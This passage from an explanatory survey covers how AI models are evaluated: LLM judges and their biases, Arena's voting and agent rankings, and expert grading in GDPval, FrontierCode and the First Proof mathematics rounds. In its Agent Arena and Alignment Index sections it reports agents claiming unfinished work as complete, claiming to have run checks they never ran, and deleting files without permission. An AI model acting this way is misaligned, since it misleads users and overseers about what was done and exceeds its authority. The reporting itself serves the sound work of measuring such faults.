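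Hiding the models' names doesn't solve this, because a judge may recognise its own style. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that models trained to recognise their own text better also favoured it more. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) reduced the bias by replacing a few words in the answers with synonyms. But when they removed the differences in style more thoroughly, the bias returned, which suggests that judges also recognise something in the content.

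Using a judge that isn't one of the competing models helps only if the judge is also unrelated to them. Developers often train one model on text written by another, and Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges also favour "student" models trained on the judges' own text. They consider this bias harder to detect than other known biases of LLM judges.

### Spotting flaws in research plans

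In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) present a harder test for both models and people. They used language models to extract experiment designs from prominent machine learning papers and to make a second version of each with one methodological flaw. For instance, a tampered design might tune a system on its test data, which inflates the result. The benchmark has 1,858 pairs of designs. The typical design is about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changes 2% of the text, or roughly 20 words.

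The judge must pick the sounder of two designs. Each model sees every pair twice, with the order reversed, and scores only if it is right both times, so guessing would score 25%. The best models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored about 78 to 79%. (Fable 5 refused some questions, so the researchers used Opus 5's answers for those.) When each order is counted separately, they were right 86 to 88% of the time. The older Opus 4.6 was right 66% of the time when each order is counted separately but only 43% of the time in both orders, so its choice often depended on which design came first.

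When models chose the flawed design, they had often identified the relevant issue but judged it acceptable. Some treated the change as standard practice, and others took extra detail or openness about a procedure as a sign of rigour. Plausible detail can therefore mislead a model much as a confident tone misleads a crowdworker.

Help also improved the models' judgement. The researchers gave some models separate reviews of both designs, without revealing that either contained a deliberate flaw, and accuracy rose on a set of difficult pairs. Telling a model that one design was flawed also helped, and naming the type of flaw helped more. A real reviewer wouldn't have that information, or a nearly identical sound design for comparison. When models scored each design alone, the best, Opus 5, scored the sound version higher only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

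Some of the models' apparent errors may be faults in the benchmark. People with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, and from their judgments Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark's pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. In many of the others, the altered design was a reasonable alternative. A perfect judge could therefore score as low as 86%, so the best models would be closer to the highest achievable score than they appear.

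Before learning which design was flawed, the human reviewers also said which they thought was better. They chose the sound design in 123 of the 210 pairs (59%), chose the flawed one in 73, and were undecided about 14. The researchers warn against treating this as a measure of human performance. They asked for a choice mainly to get reviewers to engage with the designs, and the sample contained an unusually large share of pairs that strong models had failed. Weighting the results to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty raises the figure only to about 62%. The reviewers also had an advantage over the models, because they knew one design was altered and could see the differences highlighted.

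After making their choice, reviewers read a description of the flaw. In 46 of the 73 cases where they had preferred the flawed design, they then accepted the flaw as real and consequential. This could mean that people can confirm flaws they don't find themselves, which is what makes critiques useful. It could also mean that they deferred to the explanation, though not always, since they called the flaw invalid in 13 cases and ambiguous in 14.

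## Public voting on paired answers

Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, runs the best-known public ranking of language models. Visitors rate the models without training or pay, and nobody points out an answer's mistakes to them. The site's millions of votes average out most of the random error that affects small experiments, so the main question is what the votes measure.

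### One vote, from prompt to score

Arena sends a user's prompt to two models drawn at random and shows their answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The user picks the better answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking, and neither do votes in a separate mode where users choose which two models to compare.

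Arena then filters the votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes one filter for answers that reveal a model's identity and another for users whose votes look arbitrary. Arena calculates the scores from the remaining votes with the Bradley–Terry model.

Since May 2026, Arena has turned one in ten ordinary single-model chats into a comparison between two randomly chosen models, so some votes now come from people who didn't set out to compare models. These chats tend to involve longer and harder prompts. Their votes also revealed a bias towards the answer on the left and another towards models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them from the scores. The correction works on average, but the bias towards the left-hand answer means that some of these voters can't have been choosing on merit.

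By February 2026, Arena (2026) had more than 5 million votes, but the leading scores are so close that even this many can barely separate them. Around September, Arena's list of the best performers at each price for text prompts included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (1506 points) and Claude Opus 4.6 (1505), Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 (1500) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (1493). A one-point lead means winning 50.14% of votes, and detecting it reliably would take about 950,000 direct comparisons. Opus 4.6 joined the ranking in February and Fable 5 in June, so four months of progress at Anthropic raised its score by only one point.

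One likely reason is that most prompts are too easy to separate the best models. In November 2025, Arena added a ranking for expert-level prompts, which it identifies by how specific they are and how much reasoning they need. These made up only 5.5% of all prompts, and Arena reported that they separated models more sharply.

### Do voters agree with experts?

In early 2024, when Arena had about 240,000 votes, its founders compared voters' choices with those of expert raters and found good agreement. Models have improved much since then, which makes it harder to judge between their answers. Arena notes in a 2026 post about predicting votes that obvious failures have become less common and differences in quality more subtle.

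Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings to AI developers, reached a much less favourable conclusion. It examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters had preferred an answer that attributed an invented line to Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI has a commercial reason to criticise free votes. Careful raters also often disagree when two answers are nearly equal, so the 52% figure doesn't mean that voters are wrong half the time. The invented line is more worrying, because voters chose an answer that was plainly false.

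### Style control

Voters may also reward an answer for looking thorough. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), published by the research group that started the site, asked why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Its answer was style control, which adds features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + (style effect × style difference)

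Here strength is on a logarithmic scale. The first version used four features: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, the difference is:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. It is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 words, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 words. A computer then rescales these differences and estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together. If models win more often when their answers are longer, those extra wins are attributed to length rather than to the models' strengths.

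Length mattered far more than formatting, with an estimated effect of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual for rescaled features, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win 56% of votes. That equals a lead of about 43 rating points, nearly three times the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026. After controlling for style, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

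Style control can also remove credit that a model deserves. Some answers are longer because they include their reasoning, and voters may prefer them for it. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, which arises because the method only measures correlations in existing votes. Randomly showing voters long or short versions of the same answer would measure the effect of length better.

Style control also can't correct for anything it doesn't measure. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed more errors in assertive answers, but a confident tone doesn't change the heading and word counts that style control uses. If a true answer and a false one have the same length and formatting, style control doesn't change the vote between them.

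### The Llama 4 affair and private testing

In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick entered Arena's leaderboard in second place. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that users were puzzled because the model they tried didn't seem better than others ranked below it. Meta had submitted a different version, optimised for conversation, from the one it released publicly. The Canadian news site BetaKit reports that Arena changed its policy and said Meta's conduct did not match what Arena expected. Surge AI reports that when someone asked the Arena version what time it was, it replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but never answered the question.

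Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond Meta. They examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena, and the team began investigating because it suspected that Arena was showing one of those models to users too rarely. This gave them a stake in the result, but much of their evidence came from Arena's public records.

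Singh and colleagues' most prominent charge concerned private testing, in which AI companies can enter several unreleased models under codenames and publish only the score of the one they release. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025. They argued that only a few favoured companies knew private testing was possible.

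A company that can keep its best score and discard the rest gets an inflated score, even if the models it entered are identical. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two copies of the same Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap.

The size of the gain is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent results, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a short rebuttal, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve, so its result depended on the width the researchers chose. The rebuttal reports negligible differences in a simulation with 50 identical variants.

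A rough calculation suggests a figure between the two. With 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a typical error of about 8 points. If 27 identical variants were scored independently, the highest score would on average be about two typical errors, or 16 points, too high. That is far less than 100 points, but it still matters when the leading models' scores are so close.

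New votes shrink this error, because luck in the first 2,000 votes doesn't carry over to later ones. After another 2,000 votes, the error would fall to about 8 points. LMArena made this point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, LMArena introduced a "preliminary" tag for models that companies had tested anonymously before release.

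But more votes don't remove real differences between the variants. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model that did about equally well in the company's own tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them, though part of that gap may be chance. A company with 27 different versions can choose the one voters like most, and that version's score will accurately measure voters' preference. But the company will have selected for everything voters reward, which may include length and flattery as well as quality.

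Arena argued in a statement reported by The Logic that this testing helps companies find the version its community likes best and doesn't bias the ranking. It told The Decoder that it tries to meet every company's request for testing, and it promised to state explicitly that all of them may test several variants. The software developer Simon Willison replied that this misses the main objection. Companies still have an incentive to enter dozens of models and hide the weaker results, he said, and the public loses useful information about how well those companies are doing.

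### Who gets the votes and prompts

Each contest also gives the competing companies valuable data on what users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of contests, while the highest share for any model from Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Arena told The Decoder that it was considering a fairer way to choose which models to show, and pointed out that it had published millions of user interactions for anyone to use.

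Scores may also be less accurate when some models appear in more comparisons than others. The University of Michigan (2025) describes a study that tested, partly on Arena data, how well several rating systems predicted results not used to calculate the ratings. The Bradley–Terry model was accurate only when each model had been in a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a system used in competitive video games, was more consistent when the numbers were uneven.

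To find out how much Arena data could help a company, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data. They compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
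| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that a company can train for Arena without making its model better in general. One multiple-choice test is a narrow measure of general quality, though, and a model may give more helpful answers without knowing more facts. The experiment also used a language model as the judge, so it doesn't show how much the win rate would have risen with human voters.

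Part of the gain may come from repeated prompts. About 7% of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January, so a company that has one month's prompts already has some of the next month's test.

In October 2026, Arena reported that training an image generator partly on 5 million of Arena's own votes moved the model up to second place in the live image ranking. The ranking can't show whether the model learned to make better pictures or learned what Arena voters like.

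Finally, Singh and colleagues charged that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its public code listed only 47 as retired. Retired models keep a score based on old prompts, while the mix of prompts keeps changing. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that is good at Russian would score too low if Arena retired it early. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four, though the simulated models had very uneven skills, which would exaggerate the effect. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

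### How few votes can change the order

When scores are this close, a small number of votes can decide which model comes first. Suppose a model has won 5,000 of its 10,000 votes. Another 29 wins would raise its win rate from 50% to 50.14% and its score by one point. Removing 29 losses would have the same effect. So if two models are one point apart, adding or removing 0.3% of one model's votes can reverse their order. Closing a 13-point gap, like the one between Fable 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, would take about 390 extra wins.

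Arena publishes a margin of error with each score and shows models as tied when the margins are too wide to separate them. The margins account for chance but not for dishonest votes.

A cheat would first have to identify the chosen model, because the names stay hidden until after the vote. If the model appears in 3.3% of contests, casting 29 votes for it would take about 880 contests. But some people may recognise it easily. The experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study had learned the habits of AI models, and a company could identify its own model by searching its records for an answer's exact text. Arena's filter for unusual voting patterns should catch someone who votes at random or always for one company, but it would have more trouble with someone who votes honestly in every contest except those with the chosen model.

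### Checking facts as well as counting votes

In July 2026, Arena began to measure something its voters often can't judge. Arena now offers a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, calculated as follows:

1. Software takes a random sample of contests and extracts each factual claim in the two answers, keeping only claims that the web can confirm or refute.
2. AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims with verified labels.
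3. Arena averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.
4. A combined Bradley–Terry model gives these results 25% of the weight and human votes the rest.

An answer that makes no checkable claims ties on accuracy with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. A model that never makes a checkable claim would therefore do well on accuracy, but voters would penalize it.

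Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 contests. In ordinary text contests, answers contained five claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors occurred independently, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in certain answers, so the share would be lower.

The correlation between a model's popularity and its accuracy was positive but weak. Most of the top models lost points as accuracy received more weight. OpenAI's and xAI's models rose or stayed level, Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Voters' ratings of nearly every company's models had been rising, but according to Arena, only OpenAI had also steadily improved its accuracy. Google's most accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025.

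This is the clearest recent evidence that a model can score higher with voters without being more truthful. Both answers in a contest respond to the same prompt, so the result can't be due to some models getting harder questions. It may be partly due to differences in detail, because a more detailed answer has more chances to be wrong.

The new measure can also be wrong, because the search agents make mistakes and the web contains errors. Every claim counts equally, so a wrong date lowers the score as much as a wrong dose of medicine. Averaging also lets a model raise its score by adding irrelevant facts. An answer whose only claim is false scores close to 0, but with nine true, irrelevant claims added it scores about 0.9. The measure also misses many serious mistakes, such as a poor argument or bad advice, because they aren't claims that anyone can look up.

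Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checks "very pedantic" and warns that they may not match what people find useful. By default, the ranking shows scores without the accuracy adjustment.

### Predicting votes before they arrive

Later in July, Arena introduced AutoEval, which scores a new model in under an hour, before enough people have voted. Arena has the new model answer real prompts that already have answers from other models, then uses a reward model trained on millions of past votes to choose between the new and existing answers.

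To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released after that. The resulting ranking correlated with the one from human votes at more than 0.98. AutoEval put two models in the right order over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart.

That is impressive, but a high overall correlation is easier to reach when the models include weak ones as well as strong ones. The top ten in September 2026 fitted within 15 points, so many of the comparisons people care most about fall in the range where AutoEval is least reliable. (Below 5 points, human votes can't separate the models either.)

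AutoEval also repeats voters' mistakes, such as overlooking false claims. Because its reward model learns from past votes, it makes further errors when voters' tastes change. Arena lists changing tastes as a difficulty and retrains the model on recent votes. It also labels AutoEval scores and updates them once enough people have voted.

### Ranking agents by what happens

Votes on paired answers suit short replies. They work less well for agents, which may spend an hour writing and testing a program. In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, which doesn't ask users to compare anything. Each session gets one model at random, and the user sets it to work on a real task. Arena then computes five measures from the record of the session:

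- whether the user clicked to approve or disapprove of the result;
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints;
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it;
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command;
- whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist.

A model's score on each measure is its average result minus the average for all models, with every model given equal weight. Arena then averages the five scores. Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of people and tasks. If users chose their own models, experts with difficult projects might choose the strongest one and make it look worse than it is.

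Agent Arena separates some models that are nearly tied in the text ranking. In August, Arena (2026) put Fable 5 at 12.0% above average and Opus 4.6 at 6.9%, but about a month later the two were one point apart in the text ranking. The models' settings may have differed between the two rankings, but the contrast fits the idea that the best models now differ more on long tasks than on single answers.

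Random assignment doesn't guarantee good measures, and Arena soon had to replace two. The measure of how well an agent responded to corrections gave no credit for work that needed none, and a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. The measure of recovery from failed commands excluded sessions without failures, so it couldn't reward a model that made no mistakes. It also misclassified some commands, for example by counting a search with no results as a failure. Arena corrected the first measure on 30 September and the second on 12 October, and reported that many models' scores on the second had shifted. For about four months, the ranking had undervalued getting things right the first time, which better agents do more often.

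The second correction uses an LLM judge to decide whether a command failed and why. This should be more accurate than the simple rules it replaced, but it lets the judge's mistakes affect the ranking.

In November, Arena revised the system again and introduced indexes for different kinds of work. The figures below come from Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covered 69 models and more than a million sessions on 22 November.

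| Model, at its highest setting | Coding Index | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 1,334 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,329 | 1,346 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,279 | 1,298 |

Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points, but on task completion it is 4 points ahead of Opus 5.5 and 8 behind Sonnet 5.5, so most of its lead must come from the other measures: praise, response to corrections and reliable use of commands. Someone who cares only about task completion might reasonably choose Sonnet 5.5, which cost about a quarter as much for a typical task ($8.38 against $33.11). How much each measure should count is a matter of judgement, even with data from more sessions.

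Users' reactions have the same weakness as votes, because people can only complain about faults they notice. Arena found that agents sometimes presented unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believed the agent might well click to approve. Others may give up and leave without clicking. If one model drives away more dissatisfied users than another, the remaining clicks will make it look better than it is.

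### Looking for misconduct

The Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, directly measures faults of this kind in agents' sessions. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists three: actions the user didn't authorise, false attribution, and deceptive claims to have completed a task. The first version covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. But Arena found that leading models still sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run.

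The index can count failures that the user never noticed, which votes and approval clicks cannot. It also covers ordinary work, which gives an agent fewer signs that it is being tested than a staged experiment does. But it only counts the misconduct it detects. If a new model hides its failures better, its score will rise just as it would if the model had become more honest. The index can also miss rare failures, because its 90,000 sessions come to about 3,300 per model, and a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions would usually not appear.

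Arena is now a business that earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies, including the ones it ranks, as it openly says. On the day it launched the Alignment Index, it also announced $200 million in new investment at a valuation of $3.1 billion. There is no evidence that Arena has adjusted scores to please a customer, and some of its decisions must have displeased customers, since the accuracy ranking lowered the scores of most leading models. Arena has also published its ranking software and the history of its scores, so outsiders can check much of the arithmetic. They have less control over which measures Arena includes and how much accuracy counts, and these choices help determine which of its customers ranks first.

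## Expert grading of professional and scientific work

Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, whether or not they know the subject well. Companies also want models to produce whole pieces of work, such as a sales forecast, a change to a program or a mathematical proof. Judging these takes someone who does such work for a living. A model may produce in minutes what an expert needs half a day to check, so expert grading has to be affordable as well as accurate.

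### GDPval, step by step

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested whether models could match experienced professionals at tasks from their own jobs. The OpenAI team worked as follows:

1. They picked nine large sectors of the US economy and, within them, 44 occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work. These include lawyers, nurses and software developers.
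2. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Reviewers checked every task at least three times.
3. Each model attempted 220 of the 1,320 tasks, three times each.
4. Three graders from the same occupation compared each attempt with the professional's deliverable. Neither carried a label, and graders had to justify their choice.

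The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who knew these habits, like the experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' tests, could have guessed which deliverable came from a model.

Graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest share of any model tested. It was strongest on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. Which model should rank first depends on how much appearance should count, and each grader decided that individually. All seven models in the test are now more than a year old.

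Two graders of the same attempt agreed 71% of the time, counting a win against a tie as half an agreement. Random verdicts would agree at least 50% of the time under this rule, so chance-corrected agreement is at most 0.42. If one deliverable was always better and graders made independent mistakes, 71% agreement would mean that a single grader picks the better one about 82% of the time, and a majority of three about 92%. The graders may be more accurate than that, because some pairs were probably equally good and disagreeing about those is not a mistake. They may also be less accurate, if they share a bias such as a preference for attractive slides.

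Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automatic grader from GPT-5. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. They describe the gap as only 5%, but guessing would produce at least 50% agreement, so the grader beat chance by at most 16 points and the experts by at most 21. The grader agreed with experts less often on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which fits the evidence that LLM judges favour models related to them. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert grading.

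A win rate also counts a dull report and a wrong diagnosis as one loss each, though an employer would care a great deal about the difference. When new experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that would have been harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. In 23% of cases, they disagreed with the original verdict and thought the model's work was better. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the professional's version.

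### What checking costs

A professional took 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks, and a grader took 109 minutes to review a model's attempt at a task they hadn't seen before. At median wages, the work costs $361 and the review $86. Each model's evaluation involved 1,980 reviews (220 tasks, three attempts, three graders), which at this rate would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000. Graders presumably got faster once they knew a task, which would lower both figures, but experts this senior also earn more than the median, which would raise the cost.

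Review time limits how much a model can save its user as well. GPT-5 finished a task about 90 times faster than a professional, or in roughly 4.5 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the job personally if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, this comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, so the 90-fold speed-up falls to 1.12-fold. Even a model that always won would make the professional only 3.6 times faster if each check still took 109 minutes. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize bad work, but the graders' disagreements suggest that they sometimes don't.

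### Freelance projects, software and medicine

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which raters judge the agent's result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Arena's measure of task completion had put Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 four points apart, so whole projects may reveal differences between models that are not visible in shorter sessions.

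The rise also reduces the share of the score that raters' mistakes could account for. If raters wrongly accept 2% of failed projects, such mistakes could have made up 2.0 of the 2.5 points when the best score was 2.5%, but they make up only 1.2 points at 41.3%. However, raters will probably disagree more often. Two people who accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time, but at 41.3% they would agree only 52% of the time. Here better models have made the score more trustworthy, even though lower raw agreement might make it look less so.

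Experts can save time by writing down their standards once and letting others apply them. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, did this in FrontierCode. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models can already write correct code and that the useful question is whether a project's maintainer, who decides which changes enter the shared software, would merge (accept) it. A maintainer may still reject code that passes every test, for example because it ignores the project's conventions.

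According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent in that version gets a copy of a real project and one reported problem to fix. Graders then apply tests the agent hasn't seen and a rubric written by a maintainer, which covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, tidiness and the project's conventions. The maintainer's thinking, which takes the most effort, happens once per task instead of once per answer. However, nobody actually decides whether to merge the code, so the rubric only predicts what the maintainer would do. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, and Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it the following month, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

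Experts also disagree when they grade with rubrics. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark from 2025, grades answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines how physicians differ over whether an answer meets those criteria. It cites a 2015 study of how often pathologists agree when they read the same breast biopsies. Doctors disagreed about patients long before they began grading chatbots, so some of the variation comes from medicine itself.

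### Research ideas, before and after the work

Checking whether experts' judgments are right requires finding out how the judged work turns out, because experts can agree and still be wrong. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) did this for research ideas. In an earlier blind study, expert reviewers had rated ideas by a language model as more novel than ideas by human researchers. The new study randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea written by either an expert or the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and writing up the results, and reviewers then scored the finished projects.

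*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed, on a 10-point scale:

| Quality | Change for the model's ideas | Change for experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone ran an experiment, reviewers expected the model's ideas to be more effective than the human ideas, scoring them 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards, reviewers scored the model's ideas lower, 4.13 to 4.78. The second difference wasn't statistically significant when the researchers compared idea by idea, so the evidence shows that the model's lead disappeared, but not that the human ideas were better.

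The reviewers' average forecast of effectiveness for the experts' ideas was almost exactly right, so they weren't poor judges in general. They were wrong about one kind of idea, in one direction. According to the study, this is partly because reviewers of a proposal have to imagine results that they could read in a finished project.

The way the model's ideas were selected may have made matters worse. The model generated 4,000 candidates per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. This favours ideas that look better than they are, just as publishing only the best of many Arena scores inflates a model's rating. A human researcher who proposes one idea hasn't selected it this way.

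The second set of scores is imperfect ground truth, because the scores are still opinions and a good idea can fail because of who happened to carry it out. But random assignment should spread that bad luck evenly, and the researchers ruled out changes made during the projects as the explanation for the gap. The ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the gap may be different today. Repeating the study would take a lot of work, since the 43 projects took over 4,300 hours, more than it would take to grade a model on GDPval.

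### Refereeing proofs

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, and graders don't have to wait for an experiment to check it, but they can miss a gap in one line of a long argument. To test AI on research mathematics, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* in February 2026, and kept their answers encrypted for a short time while others tried the questions with AI.

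The first round had no formal grading, and it was hard to tell who had solved what. In the organisers' trial, models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable. OpenAI also published attempts at all ten, and its *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that people picked the best of several attempts for some problems. The company thought at least five were probably correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts' comments led the company to withdraw one it had been confident about. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that the models had together solved perhaps eight problems and written thousands of pages of garbage. Models would overstate a published result or make the crucial mistake within a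 tedious calculation, where it was hard to spot.

For the second round, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and treated the output like journal submissions. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four systems ten problems whose human proofs ran to at most eight pages. They replaced the systems' names with animal names and brought 30 specialists to Harvard for two days in June. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection. Revisions counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix the gap without anyone checking the fix.

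The editors judged five of the 39 solutions essentially flawless and passed another 12 with minor revisions. They asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19. Referees found that the systems often worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and then hurried past the hardest one. Three of the failures show how much the effort of checking can vary:

- For a problem in geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author that settled the question at once. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed.
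- For a problem about random processes, the same model cited a real result but stretched it, claiming that a property holds everywhere when the result gives it only "almost everywhere". The rest of the argument depended on this. The report notes that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.
- For a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, a system called ProofCouncil presented a claim as a known fact. The referees couldn't find it in the literature. They thought it was probably true, spent a long time looking for a proof, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

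The third kind of failure takes referees the most time. An expert can dismiss a false claim with one counterexample, but a plausible claim with no proof may require the referee to do original research. Correct solutions weren't always quick to check either. One referee found a solution rated essentially flawless "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

Referees mostly reached the same or neighbouring grades. They sat in the same building and could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, so their agreement is somewhat less impressive than agreement between strangers. Nobody planted errors for them to find, as OpenAI's contractors did with computer code, so the rate at which they passed wrong proofs is unknown. They could also compare each solution with a human one, which referees of new results cannot do.

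If all 30 referees worked both days, checking each solution took about a day and a half of specialists' time. This was usually much quicker than finding the human proof, which had taken from a few hours to several months. In GDPval, checking also took less time, about a quarter as long as doing the work by hand. But checking a proof cost far more than generating one with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, whose bill for all ten problems was $117, or about $12 a proof.

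The third round, in October 2026, discouraged systems from wasting referees' time by scoring correctness from −1 to 1 and giving 0 for declining to answer. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, answering raises a system's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system based on Claude Opus 5.5 declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right.

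The leading systems improved sharply. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36 in total and ProofCouncil, which builds on it, solved nine for $1,888. Every problem had at least one correct solution. Referees now scored exposition and credit to earlier work separately, and those scores lagged behind correctness. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition. As the mathematics becomes more reliable, more of the referees' difficulty comes from understanding correct proofs.

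Grading with a language model is cheaper than hiring experts. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a system that its developers tested on the same ten problems, using a second language model to compare its results with the published answers. They note that this method compares statements but doesn't review proofs. A system could therefore answer a yes-or-no question correctly but give a nonsensical proof.

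### What a computer-checked proof settles

Lean, a proof assistant, is a more dependable way to hand over part of the job. It is a language for writing out a statement and every step of its proof precisely enough for a computer to follow. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules, and accepts or rejects the proof regardless of how confident it sounds. Lean can also list every axiom the proof relies on, which exposes any assumption the author slipped in without proving it.

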